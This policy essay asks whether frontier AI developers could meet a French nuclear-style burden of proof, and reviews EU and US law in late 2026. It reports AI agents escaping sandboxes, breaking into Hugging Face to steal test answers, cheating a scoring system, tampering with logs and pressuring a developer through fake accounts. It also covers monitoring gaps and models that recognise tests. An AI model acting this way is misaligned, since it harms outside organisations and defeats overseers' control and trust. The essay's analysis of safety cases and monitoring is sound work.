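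*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) places the burden of proof on the technical teams within a single project to build artificial general intelligence. They would have to make an affirmative safety case to the project's board before passing each of a series of thresholds. The case would include plans for emergencies during a model's internal use, a stage that many other proposals neglect. The board, which would belong to the same organisation as the teams, would both set the acceptable level of risk and judge the case.

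Two other papers from 2025 keep the examiner separate from the developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* makes developers responsible for the safety case and recommends that states build the capacity to check it. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which recommends a treaty, quotes a definition of a safety case in which the developer shows that its product stays below maximum risk thresholds set by the regulator.

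People working on AI policy now commonly describe nuclear practice in terms of such thresholds. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, calls affirmative safety a cornerstone of modern nuclear regulation and describes it as keeping certain risks below set limits. This description fits the American regime better than the French one.

In July 2026 the French AI safety centre CeSIA drew its comparison from aviation, although France's nuclear industry also offers a precedent. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* describes the European standard for large aircraft, under which any failure that could destroy the plane must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer demonstrates that it has met the standard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) checks the demonstration, and its own pilots take part in the test flights.

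CeSIA's immediate demand was more modest. Together with six other European organisations, and researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, it asked the European Commission to enforce the EU's existing AI law. CeSIA also reports a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded body under American oversight to test the most powerful models. This would add outside testing but would not by itself require developers to prove anything.

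### The law in late 2026

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a French-style authorisation. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a safety demonstration, while California's SB 53 is clearer about models a company uses only internally.

| | French nuclear installation | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the justification? | The operator | The developer | The developer |
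| Who examines it? | ASNR | The Commission's AI Office | No regulator has to |
| Is permission needed first? | Yes, to create the installation and to start it | No | No |
| Does the law cover internal use? | Yes, from the first use of nuclear material | Disputed | Yes, through disclosure duties |

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to have. Since August 2025, these providers have had to evaluate their models and assess and mitigate the risks. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, but Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

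Under the Code, a developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report and normally gives it to the AI Office before putting the model on the European market. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margins the developer has allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate the justification. These requirements make it similar to the French safety demonstration.

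CeSIA objects that developers assess their own models against risk thresholds they set themselves. The objection to self-set thresholds would partly apply to France's nuclear system too, since the operator chooses many of the criteria in its safety report, though it must justify them to the regulator. CeSIA is also right that the Act does not generally require independent evaluation before release. The Code asks signatories to use independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

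The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, have models evaluated, order corrective measures, restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the Commission has to gather evidence and act to stop a model, whereas ASNR can stop a reactor from starting by withholding its authorisation.

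How the Act treats internal use depends on how one reads Articles 2 and 55 together. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". The Commission could examine dangerous tests before release only if the Article 2 exclusion is read narrowly.

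The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. CeSIA reports that they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI platform, to steal the answers to the exercises they were working on. In October, The Next Web wrote in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covered such tests. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

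California came closer to reversing the burden of proof in 2024 with SB 1047. *Safety Cases* (2024) quotes the bill, which called on developers to make a "positive safety determination" ruling out hazardous capabilities. Legislators softened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it that September.

SB 53, which he signed a year later and which took effect in January 2026, relies on publication instead. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment, but no official has to read the assessment before the release. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when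 a company breaks its own framework.

The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including a model evading its developer's oversight. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of those risks. The office thus learns about some dangers before a model goes on sale, but it cannot forbid the company to use it.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025, as it banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing a licence. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would replace most of it with duties similar to California's, including those on internal use. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours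 to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but still requires no approval before release. Both state laws face federal opposition, since a presidential order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

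## Could a frontier AI developer produce such a demonstration?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed tests in which AI agents had interfered with real systems outside the test. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them from affecting real systems.

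Under the 2012 French order, an operator with a hazard like this would have to identify the events that could start it and the levels of protection against it. The operator would also have to show that those levels are independent, that its assessment methods are valid, and that it has excluded the worst outcome. Based on the public evidence, a developer in late 2026 could make a fair start on the list of events but could not exclude the worst outcome.

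### What could set off an escape

The disclosed cases began in different ways. Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's models hacked their own way out of the test in the July attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's model, Claude, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

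AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

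A developer could build a list of initiating events from these cases: an attack from inside the sandbox, a configuration error, and a connection somebody allowed without foreseeing how it would be used. The list would be incomplete because it would contain only what has already gone wrong. The French order also requires an operator to consider malicious acts, which here might include an outsider planting instructions in material the agent reads.

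People disagree about what caused Anthropic's incidents. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from this claim. Nathan Calvin criticized the company for this in a list of complaints that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

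A deterministic analysis would not need to settle the dispute. The developer would assume that the connection is open and that the agent attacks whatever it can reach, just as a reactor operator assumes that the pipe breaks, and would then show that the remaining protections hold. This part of the French method transfers well because it does not require a theory of the agent's goals.

### Are the protections independent?

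The four French levels have rough counterparts in AI. Training should keep the agent from trying to break out of its sandbox. Monitoring should catch an attempt early, the sandbox should contain it, and an emergency response should limit the damage if the agent escapes.

Training did not prevent the AISI incidents. In AISI's tests and the four others, the testers had removed the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. This is standard practice because the tests are meant to measure what the model can do, but it means some of the most dangerous tests run without one protection.

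Monitoring was slow. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, which dated from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, without finding another case as serious. This second search was thorough, but a monitor that detects an incident six months late cannot stop it from growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the company's disclosed lapses.

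The OpenAI incident is the best evidence on independence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs.

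Separate sandboxes therefore did not provide independent protection, and agents that can alter logs threaten monitoring as well as containment. Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts may not be an independent check either, since the reviewer may share the reviewed model's blind spots.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose that three safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If they are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

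0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or once in a million.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause alone has a probability of

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000.

The chance that all three safeguards fail together for separate reasons adds less than one in a million, so the joint failure rate is about 500 times the first answer. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change that rate. The developer would do better to find and remove the shared cause.

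The illustration is also optimistic, because it treats failures as chance events. An agent trying to complete a task may try one route after another until it finds a gap, whereas a pump does not search for a moment when its back-up is out of service.

### Are the methods of assessment valid?

As a second illustration, suppose a developer wants to show by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that an agent escapes less than once in 10,000 trials. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no escape in *n* independent trials would be 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* reaches about 30,000. The developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without an escape. AISI's 43 runs, even if all had gone well, would have shown only that the rate was below about 7 per cent.

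Computers can run 30,000 trials, but the trials must also represent the conditions in which the agent will work, which is harder to achieve. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, whereas AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The models, tasks and internet connections differed, and one incident may span several transcripts, so both results could be correct. But a developer could cite Anthropic's figure to argue that escapes are extremely rare, and a critic could cite AISI's to argue that they are common.

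The problem is worse if a model behaves differently when tested, because then no number of trials can show how it behaves elsewhere. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when tested again, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, which would support the developer's safety demonstration, or they may have recognised the test, which would invalidate the result.

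The four misconfigured tests may instead overstate how readily Claude would attack a system it knew to be real. Its instructions described a simulation, so it may have taken an attack on a real company for part of the exercise.

The French order requires the operator to qualify its computer models for the domain in which it uses them. AI has no accepted equivalent. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but training may have taught the models only to do well on them.

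### Can a developer exclude the worst outcome?

The worst outcome would be an escaped agent that causes catastrophic harm faster than anyone can respond. A French operator would have to show that this was physically impossible or, failing that, show with high confidence that it was extremely improbable.

A developer can make it physically impossible for an agent to reach outside systems only by running it on a computer with no network hardware. The misconfigured tests show that a software setting or a sentence in the agent's instructions is a poor substitute. Developers could not test everything this way, because many agents are meant to work on connected systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that under current systems AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better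 security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

That leaves extreme improbability, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to arguing for it. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, covers more than escapes from tests. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that it has not noticed and that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they do, it considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A French nuclear operator could not justify excluding a vessel rupture in those terms.

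Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" on four claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. It words each claim as "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Together they support a stronger conclusion only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. The three safeguards raised the same problem. A model that was good at hiding its goals could make several of these lines of evidence misleading at once.

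Anthropic itself lists other limitations. Its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, they may have stronger hidden capabilities, and their capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. Such a sudden change is a cliff-edge effect, and a French operator must show that its margins avoid these effects.

### What METR made of Anthropic's argument

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the closest real case to an outside examination of a safety demonstration for frontier AI. In that section, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for the models it had on 15 July 2026. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact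 the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

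An examiner can believe that a system is safe without thinking that its maker has shown it. That belief may draw on anything the examiner knows, but a French operator must supply the justification itself to get authorisation, even if the engineers who read its file privately expect the reactor to run without trouble. Anthropic got its favourable conclusion partly because of its current model's limited capabilities. The next model may be more capable, and the weaknesses in the monitoring will still be there.

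METR (2026) had drawn the same distinction in its review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, agreeing that the risk was very low but finding the evidence inadequate to establish it. One survey that Anthropic relied on had too small a sample, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own evaluations, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) also relied partly on the fact that the model had already been in use for weeks without a major incident. A nuclear operator cannot offer that sort of evidence before starting a reactor for the first time.

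Best guesses about a new kind of hazard are often wrong, and a developer that can rely on them has little reason to produce better evidence. These are reasons to refuse permission even when the examiners think the risk is low, though refusal has drawbacks and a developer could reasonably call it formalism.

Later in the autumn, METR saw far more of Anthropic's data for two further assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

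### Objections to the burden of proof

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which covers 43 works, shows that many critics who say AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the comparison to help are not discussing reactor licensing. Chesterman, Cha, and Law and Ho doubt that an international agency could monitor diffuse, fast-changing software as the IAEA monitors nuclear material. The works on domestic safety regulation, including those by Judge and colleagues and by Stein and colleagues, are more optimistic. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction explicit by comparing loss of control over AI with a reactor meltdown instead of an arms race.

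**Review takes years, while models change in months.** In the survey, Hausenloy and Dennis argue that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. Britain's assessment of the EPR took about five years, and even METR's light review appeared 14 weeks after the date Anthropic's report covered. But a regulator could approve a test environment once for agents up to a stated level of capability, instead of reviewing every model from scratch, much as France reuses one demonstration across a series of reactors. This would save a lot of time until a model exceeded that level. The developer would then have to wait, and the remaining disagreement would be over whether the delay is worth it.

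**A heavy burden favours large firms.** Buhl and colleagues respond that few companies would fall under the requirement and that those companies could afford it. Kierans and colleagues add that good documentation can save money. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that it can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. This doesn't show that a full safety demonstration would pay for itself. The slow progress of France's new reactor companies suggests that a demanding safety file holds newcomers back, though immature designs and lack of money also play a part. A threshold could exempt small developers unless they wanted to train a frontier model.

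**The regulator would lack the expertise.** In the survey, Judge and colleagues want the regulator to have deep technical knowledge in-house. Stein and colleagues would let private auditors examine governance and security, while a public body took part directly in the evaluations most critical to safety. The Hugging Face investigation is somewhat encouraging, since three outsiders learned a good deal in six days. But access by invitation limited them, because OpenAI defined the period that counted as the incident. A regulator with legal powers could set that period itself, but it would have to compete with the companies for the few people able to do the work.

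**Proof before release misses risks in training and internal use.** The 2026 incidents happened during tests, so a check before release would have come too late for many of them. This objection applies to laws that take effect only when a product reaches the market, but the French sequence requires permission before the first nuclear material enters the installation. A comparable AI rule would require permission before an agent first received powerful tools or access to the company's own systems. Outsiders have already tried to assess this stage. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside AI companies. Training is harder to fit into the sequence because a model gains abilities gradually and no moment corresponds to loading the fuel.

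### Objections to the French methods

A government could agree that developers should bear the burden of proof and still reject the French way of meeting it. The most serious technical objection is that AI lacks the settled physics and fixed designs of reactors. Engineers can calculate how hot a fuel rod will get after a pipe breaks, but no comparable calculation can predict how a new model will respond to an unexpected message. In the survey, Sepasspour points to AI's fast and uncertain development, while Judge and colleagues and Stein and colleagues both mention its "black box" nature.

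The objection applies more strongly to predicting the model's behaviour than to analysing containment, because a sandbox is ordinary computing equipment whose design engineers can inspect and, in places, verify mathematically. Judge and colleagues recommend such formal verification where feasible. A developer could therefore assume the worst about the agent's behaviour and focus its proof on the barriers. This approach would suit a closed test much better than deploying an agent that needs access to customers' systems, where the developer has to rely on the agent's own behaviour.

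Doubts remained about the Flamanville vessel even though the physics was settled, but EDF could at least learn something about the metal by testing similar forgings to destruction. An AI developer can test an exact copy of the model it will deploy and still not know whether the copy behaved as it would in normal use.

Cotra objects to the form of the exercise because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking structured safety cases and more producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risks and looking for ways to test them. This would also help address the common complaint that people who write safety cases argue for a conclusion chosen in advance.

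Her proposal is compatible with a burden of proof, because a regulator could require developers to open their systems to such investigations and withhold permission until the results were good enough. Cotra expects that the industry will eventually need shared technical standards with uniform enforcement, but she worries that nobody yet knows enough to write them. A regulator that imposed the burden now would have to judge each file without such standards. The French regulator did this during its decades of technical dialogue, but its experts understood reactors much better than an AI regulator's experts understand frontier AI.
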